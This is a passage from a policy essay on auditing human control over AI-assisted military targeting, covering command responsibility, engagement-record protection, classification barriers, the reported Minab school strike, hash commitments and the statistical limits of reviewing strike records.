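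Commanders can be responsible for crimes they didn't order. Under Protocol I, superiors are liable if they knew about a subordinate's crime, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and didn't take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. The International Criminal Court's statute also covers military commanders who should have known in the circumstances. If liability depends on the information a commander actually had, commanders have less incentive to audit, because one who never asked for an audit might be safer than one who ignored a worrying report. Ignorance is a weaker defence under the court's test.

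Courts also have to avoid hindsight. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the devastation of northern Norway, because he could honestly have thought it necessary on the facts as they appeared to him. When Britain ratified Protocol I, it stated that commanders decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The preamble to the EU's aviation regulation similarly advises against prosecuting officials who analyse safety reports for decisions that were appropriate given what they knew, even if those decisions later prove wrong.

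Information can be "reasonably available" even if the operator never looked at it. Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their target, so it matters if the operator could have opened a second camera feed in three seconds but didn't.

| Legal question | Logged facts that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operator intend to hit civilians, or recklessly accept the risk? | Copy of the screen; spoken or typed doubts; earlier approvals made before the image loaded | What the operator believed |
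| Did the operator take feasible precautions? | Other cameras and their status; time remaining; whether reject worked | Whether waiting would have been too dangerous |
| Was the decision reasonable at the time? | Screen, briefings and messages up to the approval; error rates the operator had been told | What a comparable operator would have decided |
| Did the commander know, or should the commander have known? | Audit findings, complaints and alerts, with the times they arrived and were opened | Whether the commander understood them |
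| Did the commander act? | Orders, changes to the software, suspensions, referrals to prosecutors | Whether more was feasible |

The times at which information reached the operator's console are especially important. A photograph of pipes would be damning if it arrived five minutes before the strike, but irrelevant to the operator's guilt if it arrived an hour after.

### Three designs for an engagement record

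A force could protect everything in the engagement record, protect nothing, or split the record into an open part and a protected part.

| Design | What an operator would probably do | What a victim's family could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | Report mistakes and near misses fairly freely | That the force reviewed the attack, and perhaps what it changed |
| No protection | Say little, and keep doubts off recorded channels | The most in principle, but only if someone opens a case and the evidence comes out |
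| Split record | Talk to safety analysts, but remain careful on live audio | The facts of the attack and whether a prosecutor received them, but not the operator's safety interview |

All three depend on how much of the record is classified, because secrecy could keep even the open part from the family.

#### Full protection

Supporters of full protection can argue that honest mistakes greatly outnumber crimes, and that a single candid report could prevent many deaths. If an operator admits to nearly attacking a truck full of pipes, the force can warn every other crew that afternoon. An operator who expects a prosecutor to read the report may keep quiet, and no sensor will record the reason for the near miss.

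The objection is that the people under attack never agreed to this bargain. A pilot shares the risk of a crash with the passengers, whereas a drone operator can make a fatal mistake from safety hundreds of kilometres away. A state that sealed its best evidence would also struggle to show that it had seriously looked for war criminals. Even in civil aviation, supporters of protection don't ask for immunity. "We're not going to have immunity nor should we," a speaker said of the industry in a Flight Safety Foundation article.

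Sealing data can also hurt innocent people. AVweb warned in the 1990s that if the FAA couldn't use monitoring data to prosecute pilots, pilots might not be able to use it to defend themselves. Similarly, an operator accused of firing at children would want the court to see the recording if it showed that no children were visible on the screen.

#### No protection

If safety data had no protection, investigators could use all of it, as they used the log and the cabin video after the Tempe crash. This would give victims the best chance of a prosecution and careful operators the best chance of being cleared.

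Armed forces can also counter the pilots' threat by ordering operators to use a recorder and designing one they can't switch off or erase. IFALPA still wants airline crews to have an erase function because recordings have been misused in the past. But no one can order an operator to volunteer a doubt. Operators could discuss a questionable target in the corridor instead of on the radio, and analysts would lose the kind of recorded conversation that let investigators trace how mentions of children dropped out of the reports before the Uruzgan attack.

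#### A split record

In a split record, the open part would hold what the system stored automatically, including sensor data, the copy of the screen, commands, messages and times. The protected part would hold what people later told safety analysts, and the analysts' opinions. Live audio is the hardest item to place. Aviation protects it, but it may be the only evidence of what an operator knew before firing. It therefore probably belongs in the open part, even if some operators then choose their words with a future court in mind.

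An English court has divided evidence in roughly this way. In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, killing 11 people. The jet had no flight recorder, but two cockpit cameras had filmed the flight. In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), police asked the High Court of England and Wales for material held by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which can compel people to answer its questions. Police got the film but not the pilot's interviews or the witness statements, according to *David Manknell acting for Air Accident Investigation Branch* (2016), from the London barristers' chambers 1 Crown Office Row. The judges refused the rest because releasing it could have "a serious and obvious chilling effect" on future investigations, according to IBTimes UK's *Shoreham air crash*.

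The jury watched the film and acquitted the pilot in 2019. The division was harder to maintain after the trial. Police had to return the footage but kept copies, which the High Court of England and Wales recorded as an accepted serious breach of its order. The BBC tried to obtain the film and failed (1 Crown Office Row's *David Manknell acts for the AAIB in High Court refusal* (2019)). The coroner, who had to establish how the victims died, couldn't use protected material even though the jury had seen it in open court, according to the UK Inquest Law Blog's *A coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation*. Rules for a split record should specify in advance what families can see, so that they don't have to fight for it after a trial.

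For weapons, the split also needs a rule for sending cases to a prosecutor, because otherwise commanders could keep every case on the safety side. An office outside the chain of command could be required to refer the open part whenever there was:

- credible evidence that the attack had killed or injured a civilian;
- an approval before the operator could have seen the target;
- an attack after someone had reported civilians and nobody had resolved the report;
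- a missing or altered record without a good explanation.

A referral would start a criminal inquiry without presuming guilt. The inquiry should cover the commander's decisions and the system's design as well as the operator's actions, since the operator is the easiest person to blame.

The second trigger matters because careless approvals often harm no civilians. If 95% of nominations are sound, an operator who approves ten without looking has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of approving only sound ones. A rule triggered only by civilian deaths would probably miss this operator. But if every civilian death leads to a referral, operators may come to see each referral as an accusation, even though many will involve no crime. The prosecutor would have to quickly close cases where there was clearly no crime and tell the operators that they were closed.

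Victims' advocates could fairly object that the protected part might contain the only confession. Suppose an operator tells a safety analyst, "I knew they were farmers." Staying silent about that would conflict with the state's duty to pursue war crimes. The analyst should stop the interview and refer the attack, as the Air Force's monitoring staff must stop their analysis when they find intentional disregard for safety. Prosecutors would then work from the open part and their own interviews, and some guilty operators would escape conviction for lack of evidence. A force could avoid this by excluding admissions of deliberate crimes from its promise of confidentiality, but it would have to tell operators about the exception before they spoke.

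## Secrecy and outside review

Outsiders will learn nothing from an engagement record if all of it is classified, however a force divides it between prosecutors and safety analysts. Civil aviation mostly avoids this problem. Annex 13 requires each state to have an accident investigation authority independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who might interfere. The state should publish a final report within 12 months if it can, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary. The families of the Air India victims distrust the investigators, but they had a preliminary report within about a month. Citigroup also had to answer to regulators it didn't control, and those regulators published their findings.

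The aviation rules don't cover armed forces, because Article 3 of the Chicago Convention excludes state aircraft, including those in military, customs and police service. The laws of war may still require a state to investigate an attack, but the state can choose the investigator and doesn't have to publish the result.

### The legal barriers

In the United States, the first barrier for someone outside the government who wanted the record of the truck strike would be classification. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, let officials classify information about military operations, weapons and intelligence if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The order prohibited classifying information to hide crimes or mistakes or to prevent embarrassment, but the people applying that rule often work for the organisation whose conduct is in question.

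A request under the Freedom of Information Act would probably fail next, because the Act exempts properly classified records. It also exempts privileged material, such as confidential safety interviews, and records that other statutes protect, such as flight monitoring data. An agency may refuse to confirm that a record exists. The requester can sue, and the judge can read the documents in private, but judges usually defer to officials on national security. One exception came in 2013, when a federal appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records about drone strikes, because officials had discussed the strikes in public.

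If a victim's family sued for damages, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which removes evidence from a case and sometimes ends it. The leading precedent is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber testing secret equipment had crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal without reading the report. Decades later, after the Air Force had declassified it, the daughter of one of the dead men found a copy online. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment but showed that the Air Force had failed to make changes meant to prevent engine fires. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that the report could have seemed sensitive when the Air Force withheld it.

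Some of the evidence may belong to another country. Intelligence services share information on the condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission, so if an ally's satellite supplied the image of the truck, the ally could veto its release. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal published seven paragraphs that drew on American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The British government had warned that publication could damage intelligence sharing. Parliament responded in 2013 with a law that largely stops courts from ordering such disclosures.

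The last barrier is commercial secrecy. The company that wrote the recognition software may own its code and training data, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use by dropping the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. This barrier is the easiest to remove, because a force can require audit rights in the contract before it buys the software.

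### The military case for secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to withhold engagement records, and those reasons apply most strongly to the details an auditor most needs.

Suppose the truck's record gives the drone's distance as 8 kilometres and includes the cropped image, in which the 6-metre truck is 120 pixels long. Each pixel then covers 5 centimetres. An enemy could work out that each pixel from the same camera would cover 10 centimetres at 16 kilometres, and could then test roughly how far away a drone has to be before its software confuses pipes with rockets. If the enemy also learned that the software nominates only objects that score above 0.80, it could try out disguises until a rocket launcher scored 0.79.

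Records also reveal rules of engagement. If several hundred of them showed that operators always rejected a target when a child was visible, an unscrupulous enemy would have a reason to keep children near its launchers. Disclosure could then endanger the people the audit was supposed to protect. Other entries would expose weaknesses, such as how often the video feed fails at dusk or how long a crew takes to get a second opinion. Auditors need large collections of records, which would reveal a lot of this information even though a single record might reveal very little.

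The danger of disclosure is easiest to see before an attack. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth discussed planned air strikes in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. According to NPR's *Pentagon watchdog finds Hegseth risked the safety of U.S. forces* (2025), the Pentagon's inspector general found that an enemy who intercepted the details could have endangered American troops and the mission. That is a strong argument against publishing plans in advance, but most of it no longer applies once the aircraft have landed. A sensor's range, however, stays sensitive for as long as the sensor is in service.

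### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A July letter from 25 senators, released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), gives a reported toll of at least 175 people, including about 120 children.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from leaks. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the base, and officers at Central Command had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The senators cite later press reports that an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but did so in a tool that wasn't connected to the main targeting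 database. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date.

If these reports are right, the useful evidence existed, but much of it was years older than the attack. Even a perfect copy of the approving officer's screen might show only a target labelled as part of a naval base. To reconstruct the decision, a reviewer would need the history of the target's database entry, the analyst's note, and a log of who saw the warnings and dismissed them.

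Within a week, the first two stages of the Pentagon's standard damage assessment pointed to American responsibility, Cohen's sources said. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, then ordered an investigation by an officer from outside the command. Reuters (2026) says this type of investigation can support disciplinary action. The officer reportedly submitted the findings in April. In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was nearly over and that "transparency is important", according to Al-Monitor (2026).

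The findings then stayed inside the military. Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although the information might have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes. By early July, no one had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, a full review of the intelligence. An American official told Cohen that the outside officer's investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay since April was due to failures that went back years and needed further examination. This could explain some months of delay, but not why members of Congress, who can read classified reports, had not received even an interim version.

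Senators from both parties tried to use the annual defence bill to make Hegseth hand over the unredacted investigation and several others. The bill, which stalled in the Senate in July, would let his office spend no more than 25% of its travel budget until he did, according to WOKV's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Five days later Hegseth said there was "still an investigation ongoing", in an exchange that Rupar (2026) transcribed. The Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

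Earlier cases make it hard to believe that secrecy required all of this. Kube and Tsirkin's *Pentagon* lists past attacks on civilians in which the Pentagon disclosed its role, including the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed at least 42 people. The Pentagon published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages on the Kunduz attack within seven months.

Outsiders have reconstructed a good deal about the attack without the Pentagon's help. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined videos and photographs taken afterward, along with about 40 publicly available satellite images from the past 25 years. The research group Airwars published the names and ages of the dead (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). But such work can't show what the people who approved the target saw, or what software they used. In March, 120 Democrats in Congress asked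 whether Maven, the military's AI-enabled targeting system, had identified the school as a target, and whether a person had checked, questions that can be answered only from the military's own records.

### The casualty files

The New York Times got its 1,311 Pentagon assessments by filing Freedom of Information requests beginning in 2017 and then suing the Pentagon and Central Command. It published them in December 2021, seven years after some of the strikes. The military had made at least 2,866 assessments, so the Times had fewer than half.

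The files show how crews and analysts misread what they saw on their screens. In Ramadi in 2015, they saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building they took for an Islamic State position, and the building was bombed. A later review of the footage concluded that the object was a person of small stature, meaning a child. A reviewer of the truck strike would want this kind of evidence because it shows both the image and how people interpreted it at the time.

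The files were much less reliable about how often such errors happened. The military blamed mistaken identification for about 4% of the cases in which it accepted that civilians had died. Reporters who visited roughly 100 sites found that it had been a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The two samples differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but at least part of the gap can be explained by the assessors' methods. They relied mainly on their own side's video and almost never interviewed survivors. In the Syrian village of Tokhar, the military first reported killing 85 fighters in a 2016 attack and later accepted that 24 civilians had been among the dead. The Times found that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering, and that more than 120 villagers had died.

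None of the released documents contained a finding of wrongdoing or recorded any disciplinary action. This shows that an organisation can write thousands of assessments of its own attacks without holding anyone responsible, though it doesn't prove that anyone should have been punished. Nobody outside the military could point this out until a newspaper had spent years in court. The military redacted parts of the files before releasing them, but what remained was enough to reveal the pattern.

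### Hanan v. Germany

A court can also review how a state investigated itself. On the night of 4 September 2009, Georg Klein, a German colonel at Kunduz, ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that had become stuck on a sandbank after the Taliban stole them. Many of the people around the tankers were civilians collecting fuel. The dead included two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged 12 and 8. Estimates of the death toll ranged from a few dozen to more than 140.

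German federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in March 2010 and closed it a month later. They concluded that Klein lacked the intent required for a war crime because he had believed, after repeated calls to an informant, that only insurgents were present. Hanan argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the investigation was inadequate.

In February 2021 the court's Grand Chamber held that Germany had a duty to investigate, even though the deaths had occurred in Afghanistan, and unanimously found that it had fulfilled that duty. The court relied heavily on recordings of the radio traffic between Klein's command post and the pilots, and on infrared images from the aircraft. These supported Klein's account, and the court treated them as evidence that nobody could have manipulated. It was less impressed by the first on-site inquiries, because troops under Klein's command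 had taken part in them. It accepted this weakness because the case depended on what Klein believed when he gave the order, which those troops couldn't have changed.

The judgment shows that a court outside the country can examine a military investigation without causing obvious harm to security. But the ruling came more than 11 years after the attack, and the judges reviewed the investigation, not the decision to bomb. They did not have to determine how many people had died. The United States isn't subject to the court. The evidence was also unusually good because, as in the Uruzgan case, people in different places had discussed the target by radio and the recordings survived.

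### Partial remedies

#### Cleared inspectors

One way round the dilemma is to let a few outsiders with security clearance read everything and publish only their conclusions. Arms control has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During a challenge inspection, a state can cover sensitive equipment or let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in some other way.

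The Pentagon's inspector general already does something similar from inside the department. Besides the Signal inquiry, the office reported in May 2026 that the military's efforts to protect civilians were largely "inactive", according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). But the defence secretary can legally stop an inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds, as long as Congress is told, and President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025. An inspector whom the force can dismiss, or whose clearance it can withdraw, is much less independent than an accident investigator.

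#### Delayed release

Altmann's plan for audits after several months would protect current operations, but no single delay suits the whole record. A drone's position is out of date within hours, whereas its camera may stay in service for 20 years. Inspectors could, for example, receive the time of the approval and the operator's stated reason after six months, while the public could receive the full-resolution image only once the camera is taken out of service. Ordinary declassification would be far too slow, because American rules make it automatic only after 25 years, with exceptions.

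#### Published totals

Totals reveal the least about any one attack and are the easiest to misread. Congress requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties every year. Two anonymous officials described the unpublished report on 2025 to The Intercept. They said it listed 153 civilians killed in Yemen, while the Yemen Data Project, an outside group, counted at least 238. Fifteen attacks were still under review, so the gap may narrow. The report listed no civilian deaths in attacks on boats that the government says were smuggling drugs, although these attacks killed more than 120 people that year. The dispute over those deaths is mostly about who counts as a civilian, which a total cannot resolve.

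Casualty totals also don't measure human control. Airwars describes American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A Central Command official said machine learning had helped identify targets for those strikes, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. That figure doesn't show whether the software had nominated the target that was hit, or whether anyone had questioned the choice.

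### Hash commitments

With the other remedies, outsiders have to trust that the force didn't change the record before showing it to them. Altmann's proposal to lodge hashes with inspectors is a form of hash commitment, which removes the need for most of that trust. With SHA-256, a common hash function, each hash is a fingerprint of 256 bits. The fingerprints in this example are invented and shortened:

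| Entry in the truck's record | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| Approve pressed 9.0 seconds after image | 4f9a21c7… |
| Approve pressed 19.0 seconds after image | b8035de2… |

The procedure has five steps:

1. When the engagement ends, the system closes the record and adds a long random number to it.
2. It computes the fingerprint of the record and the random number together.
3. It sends the fingerprint at once to someone outside the force, who notes the time of arrival. The record and the random number stay with the force.
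4. Months later, an inspector asks for the record, and the force hands over both the record and the random number.
5. The inspector recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the one lodged outside.

If someone at the force had meanwhile changed 9.0 seconds to 19.0 to make the operator look more careful, the fingerprints wouldn't match. Nobody knows a practical way to create a different record with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

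The random number matters because short records are easy to guess. With 86,400 possible seconds in the day, 50 operators, 1,000 target numbers and two decisions, the original one-line file has 8.64 billion possible versions. A good graphics card could compute the fingerprint of every version and find the match within seconds. A random number of 128 bits or more makes this search infeasible.

Sending a fingerprint after every engagement would still reveal how many there had been, and when. A force can hide this by combining fingerprints in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until only one is left. For 1,024 records this takes ten rounds. The force sends out only the final fingerprint, once an hour, whether or not it has attacked anything. To prove later that a particular record was in the tree, it has to supply ten other fingerprints, which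 reveal nothing about the other records. The drawback is that someone could alter a record without detection during the hour before the final fingerprint goes out.

The same method can protect sensitive details. If the force fingerprints each field separately, with its own random number, it can show an inspector the approval time and withhold the image. The inspector will know that an image exists and that nobody can replace it before its release date.

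None of this shows that a record was true when the system wrote it. A fingerprint of the targeting database taken on the morning of the Minab strike would have covered an entry that was years out of date. It would also have covered any warnings attached to that entry, so nobody could have removed them undetected after the strike killed children.

A fingerprint also doesn't show that the records are complete. Numbering the records would expose one that someone deleted after the fingerprint went out, but an attack that the system never logged would leave no gap in the numbers. An inspector could look for missing attacks by comparing the records with the weapons used. If the depots had issued more missiles than the records and remaining stocks accounted for, the force would have to explain the difference. Cooper told senators in May that the campaign against Iran had used 13,629 munitions, and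 a fingerprint for each would fit in less than half a megabyte. Counting weapons wouldn't reveal missing records of targets that operators rejected, because a rejection doesn't use up a missile.

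## How combat changes what a record can prove

Even if secrecy did not stop an inspector from reading every engagement record in full, the inspector would often know less than a civilian investigator does. After an airliner crashes, it is obvious that something went wrong, and investigators can usually recover the recorder. In a war, the recorder may be lost, and a mistaken attack may look like a success.

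### Recorders that don't come back

A one-way drone carries its computer into the target, and the explosion destroys the stored data. An armoured recorder would add weight and cost to a weapon that armed forces buy because it is light and cheap. Aviation's crash standards also don't cover a warhead exploding beside the memory. The technology site TechRadar quotes a description of one Russian drone as having "only a camera and a computer".

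The drone could instead transmit its data before impact, but jamming often cuts the link towards the end of the flight. Developers in Russia and Ukraine have responded with software that takes over steering when this happens. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists terminal guidance and navigation without GPS among the tasks that fairly simple AI models can do aboard a drone. The missing data therefore tend to come from the seconds when software was steering, which an auditor of human control most wants to see.

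Suppose an expendable drone had attacked the truck and lost its link eight seconds before impact. The console would still hold the operator's approval and the last image received, but nobody could tell from them whether the drone hit that truck or another one on the road. This gap in the record usually covers only the end of the attack. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, such systems typically don't find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves.

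An enemy can capture a recorder that survives. Ukraine's military intelligence service has published details of the construction and electronics of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it says can search for and select targets on its own (Hubina (2025), *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes a 128-gigabyte drive with stored images, which the drone can apparently compare with its camera's view to find its way. Anyone who can read such a drive may learn where the drone was meant to go.

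The need to protect secrets gives weapon designers a reason to make a weapon's memory erase itself, whereas aviation engineers do all they can to preserve flight data. After an erasure, an auditor can't tell whether the force was protecting a secret or destroying evidence of a mistake.

Encryption eases this conflict. The drone can carry a public key, which encrypts data but can't decrypt it, while the matching private key stays at home. An enemy who captured the drone then couldn't read the log. But the software needs its images and recognition model in usable form during the flight, so capture could still expose those. Auditors couldn't use the log either if the enemy had the only copy.

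### Mistakes that nobody confirms

A force doesn't know how many of its attacks hit the wrong people, and often can't find out from its video. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a 2022 assessment by the research organisation RAND, cites a study of operations in Afghanistan in 2010. Investigators on the ground found civilian casualties in 21 cases, and reviews of aerial video had missed them in 19 of those cases.

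Those 21 are only the cases that someone eventually investigated on the ground, so they don't give a miss rate for all attacks. But the reasons for the misses apply to other attacks too. For example, a camera can't record what is under a roof. In March 2017 a coalition air strike in Mosul killed more than 100 civilians sheltering in the lower part of a building. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* recounts that neither the American nor the Iraqi forces knew they were there. Twelve investigators spent several weeks on the case, and even a perfect recording of the screen would not have shown them the civilians under the roof.

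The errors a force finds can also give a misleading picture of the ones it misses. American military sources identified 168 of the 191 incidents in which the US accepted that its campaign against Islamic State had harmed civilians. Yet outside reports accounted for 58% of the casualties identified between 2015 and 2017. RAND explains that the military was good at noticing small incidents in the open or in vehicles, and worse at noticing people killed inside buildings, where the tolls were much higher. An auditor who used only the military's findings might conclude that attacks on vehicles were the main problem.

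Sometimes video shows the people in a strike but doesn't establish whether they were combatants. After an air strike at Baghuz in Syria in March 2019, the US military acknowledged killing at least four civilians. According to the military news site Task & Purpose, it could not determine whether another 60 of the casualties were combatants, because the drone video showed several women and at least one child carrying weapons. An auditor could reasonably record 4 civilian deaths or as many as 64.

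A mistaken strike counts as a success until someone establishes the truth. The American military at first described the August 2021 attack in Kabul as a "righteous strike", and admitted only in mid-September that it had killed an aid worker and his family (Airwars). A monthly error rate calculated at the end of August would have counted that attack as a success.

### An enemy who adapts

Exceedance limits work for airlines partly because the dangers of landing don't adapt to how pilots fly. An approach 10 knots too slow is dangerous this year for the same reasons as last year. In a war, the other side changes what is normal, often in response to how its opponent behaves. Long War Journal reports, for instance, that Russia has begun training the V2U to manoeuvre away from Ukrainian interceptor drones. If interceptor crews then took longer over each engagement, a limit based on last month's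 times would flag crews whose skill hadn't changed.

An unchanged approval rate can be a worse sign than a changed one. Suppose 95 of every 100 nominations are sound and an operator approves 95. The enemy then starts hiding launchers under tarpaulins on ordinary pickup trucks, and only 80 of every 100 nominations are sound. An operator who still approves 95 looks consistent but must be approving at least 15 unsound nominations. An operator who adapts and approves only the 80 sound ones will look like an anomaly.

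Experience from one war can mislead a force in the next. According to the defence research organisation CNA, American doctrine and equipment for stopping approaching vehicles and people without killing them were based on one cause of civilian casualties seen in Bosnia. Most such incidents in Afghanistan had other causes, and casualties fell after commanders changed the guidance to address them. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, part of the Pentagon's Joint Staff, reports that the Iraqi army in 2003 mostly wore uniforms and stayed away from civilian areas. Fighters in Afghanistan hid among the population, and most civilian casualties there happened because troops mistook civilians for the enemy.

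CNA's remedy is to track the enemy's countermeasures and analyse operations in separate periods, preferably divided wherever policy changed. This is sensible, but it leaves fewer engagements in each period to estimate from.

### Decisions made before the shot

If 40 drones arrive within two minutes, one operator has three seconds for each. No one can examine targets properly at that pace, so the crew has to rely on choices made earlier, such as which area to defend, what speed and direction count as hostile, and which aircraft are friendly. Most of the human judgement then happens hours or days before the shot, so a record that begins when a target appears on the screen will miss it.

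The same is true of a weapon that looks for targets by itself. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that someone loads the V2U's navigation images before flight. If the drone selects its own target, the people involved may have decided only where to send it and what its software should look for.

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi drones and cruise missiles had been attacking the strike group, and the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for a cruise missile. The jet's two crew members ejected before it was hit. The other missile passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet.

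A record that began with the identification would show a crew firing at what they took for an incoming missile, which sounds reasonable. The Navy's investigators went back several weeks and reached a harsher conclusion. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises what they found:

- The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and had no part in planning the previous day's attack on the Houthis.
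- The system that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing intermittently, and the people on watch didn't know it wasn't working.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong, given all the information available. They also found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that the team in the control room couldn't help. An auditor who asked only what was on the screen would miss the most useful fact, which is that the people who needed to know about the fault in the identification system never learned of it. A person ordered the Gettysburg's shots. If a weapon fired on preset rules instead, the period before firing would matter even more.

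High tempo also makes it harder to assemble records afterwards. An official told RAND that after one intense series of strikes in Iraq, it took a team of ten to put three days of coalition attacks in order. Different headquarters had used different systems, and even the people running the operation had never had a complete picture.

### Who counts the attacks

A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car can call the police, and an airline's passengers know which airline they flew with, but people under an air strike may not know which country's aircraft attacked them. Rahat Gul, an Afghan whose son died in an American strike on pine nut farmers, said, "We wouldn't even know where and how to file an official complaint."

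Center for Civilians in Conflict's *In Search of Answers* examined 228 American military investigations of reported civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5% of the cases and visited the site in 16%, according to Just Security. Some had good reasons for not doing so, such as danger, but they rarely wrote them down.

The number of confirmed errors depends heavily on how hard the military looks for them. The Intercept (2021) cites a Washington Post finding that as American air strikes increased in the last years of the Afghan war, the military investigated far fewer of them for civilian casualties. In 2019 the American military estimated that it had killed 21 civilians in Syria, while outside estimates ranged from 490 to 1,118. The outside groups couldn't see the military's operational data and may have counted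 some deaths wrongly, but their errors can't explain most of a gap that large if the military seldom visits the sites.

The force also controls the exposure figure, such as the number of operations. CNA gives an example in which civilian casualties fall by 10% while the number of operations falls by half. Casualties per operation therefore rise by 80%, even though the lower total looks like progress. Outsiders can calculate that rate only if they know how many operations there were.

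Gaps in the force's own records can also hide errors. When someone reports that a strike killed civilians, military staff first check the claim against those records. Some units typed their strike logs by hand, and one American operator told RAND that "data is missing, but I can't tell you how much". If the log omits a strike, staff may reject a true report because they find no record of an attack there. The strike is then missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the error rate.

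### What 300 clean reviews would prove

Suppose inspectors choose 300 engagements at random, study each record and find no wrongful approval. The zero-failure formula used for self-driving cars gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate of wrongful approvals:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

That would be a respectable result, but the formula assumes that the inspectors would have recognised every wrongful approval they saw.

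If they recognise only a share r, a true rate of p looks to them like a rate of r × p. The bound therefore comes from solving (1 − r × p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099 / r:

| Share of errors recognised | Upper bound after 300 clean reviews | Wrongful approvals this allows in 10,000 | Clean reviews needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | About 100 | About 300 |
| Half | 2% | About 200 | About 600 |
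| 2 in 21 | 10% | About 1,040 | About 3,100 |

The last row uses the figure from Afghanistan, which is only a rough guide because those reviewers were looking for civilian casualties, and an approval can be wrongful without causing any. The sample is also so small, with 2 successes in 21, that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%, which would put the bound between 85% and 3%. Inspectors who have no idea what share of errors they recognise can't derive a useful bound from 300 clean reviews.

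The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and occur at a stable rate. One outdated database entry or faulty software version can cause errors in dozens of attacks. If the 300 engagements came equally from three periods in which the enemy behaved differently, each period would have only 100 clean reviews, and the bound on its error rate would be about 3%, even if the reviewers missed nothing.

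### Exercises and air defence sites

Much military activity is arguably closer to civilian conditions than an attack on a truck in enemy territory is, so civilian methods could still apply to it. In an exercise or a simulator, the organisers know what every target is. They can plant bad target nominations and count how many the operators approve, then give inspectors the records of those decisions and count how many of the errors they recognise. The recorders survive, and everyone involved is available for interview. Organisers can also jam the link to find out what remains of the record.

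Air defence sites that stay in one place have some of the same advantages in a real war. They can send their data to a recorder far from the launcher, and what they shoot down often lands on their own side's territory. Defense One (2023) predicted that Ukrainian forces would be able to judge the results of their Patriot missiles partly from debris, as Israel could in 1991.

Air defence crews are also likely to find out if they shoot down a friendly aircraft. On 2 March 2026 Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es the night before, and that all six crew members had survived (CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026)). Nobody could overlook the error because the victims belonged to an allied force. The 1% bound might be close to correct for this kind of mistake, but the cause took longer to establish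 than the loss. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays later reports, which Central Command hadn't confirmed, that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles.

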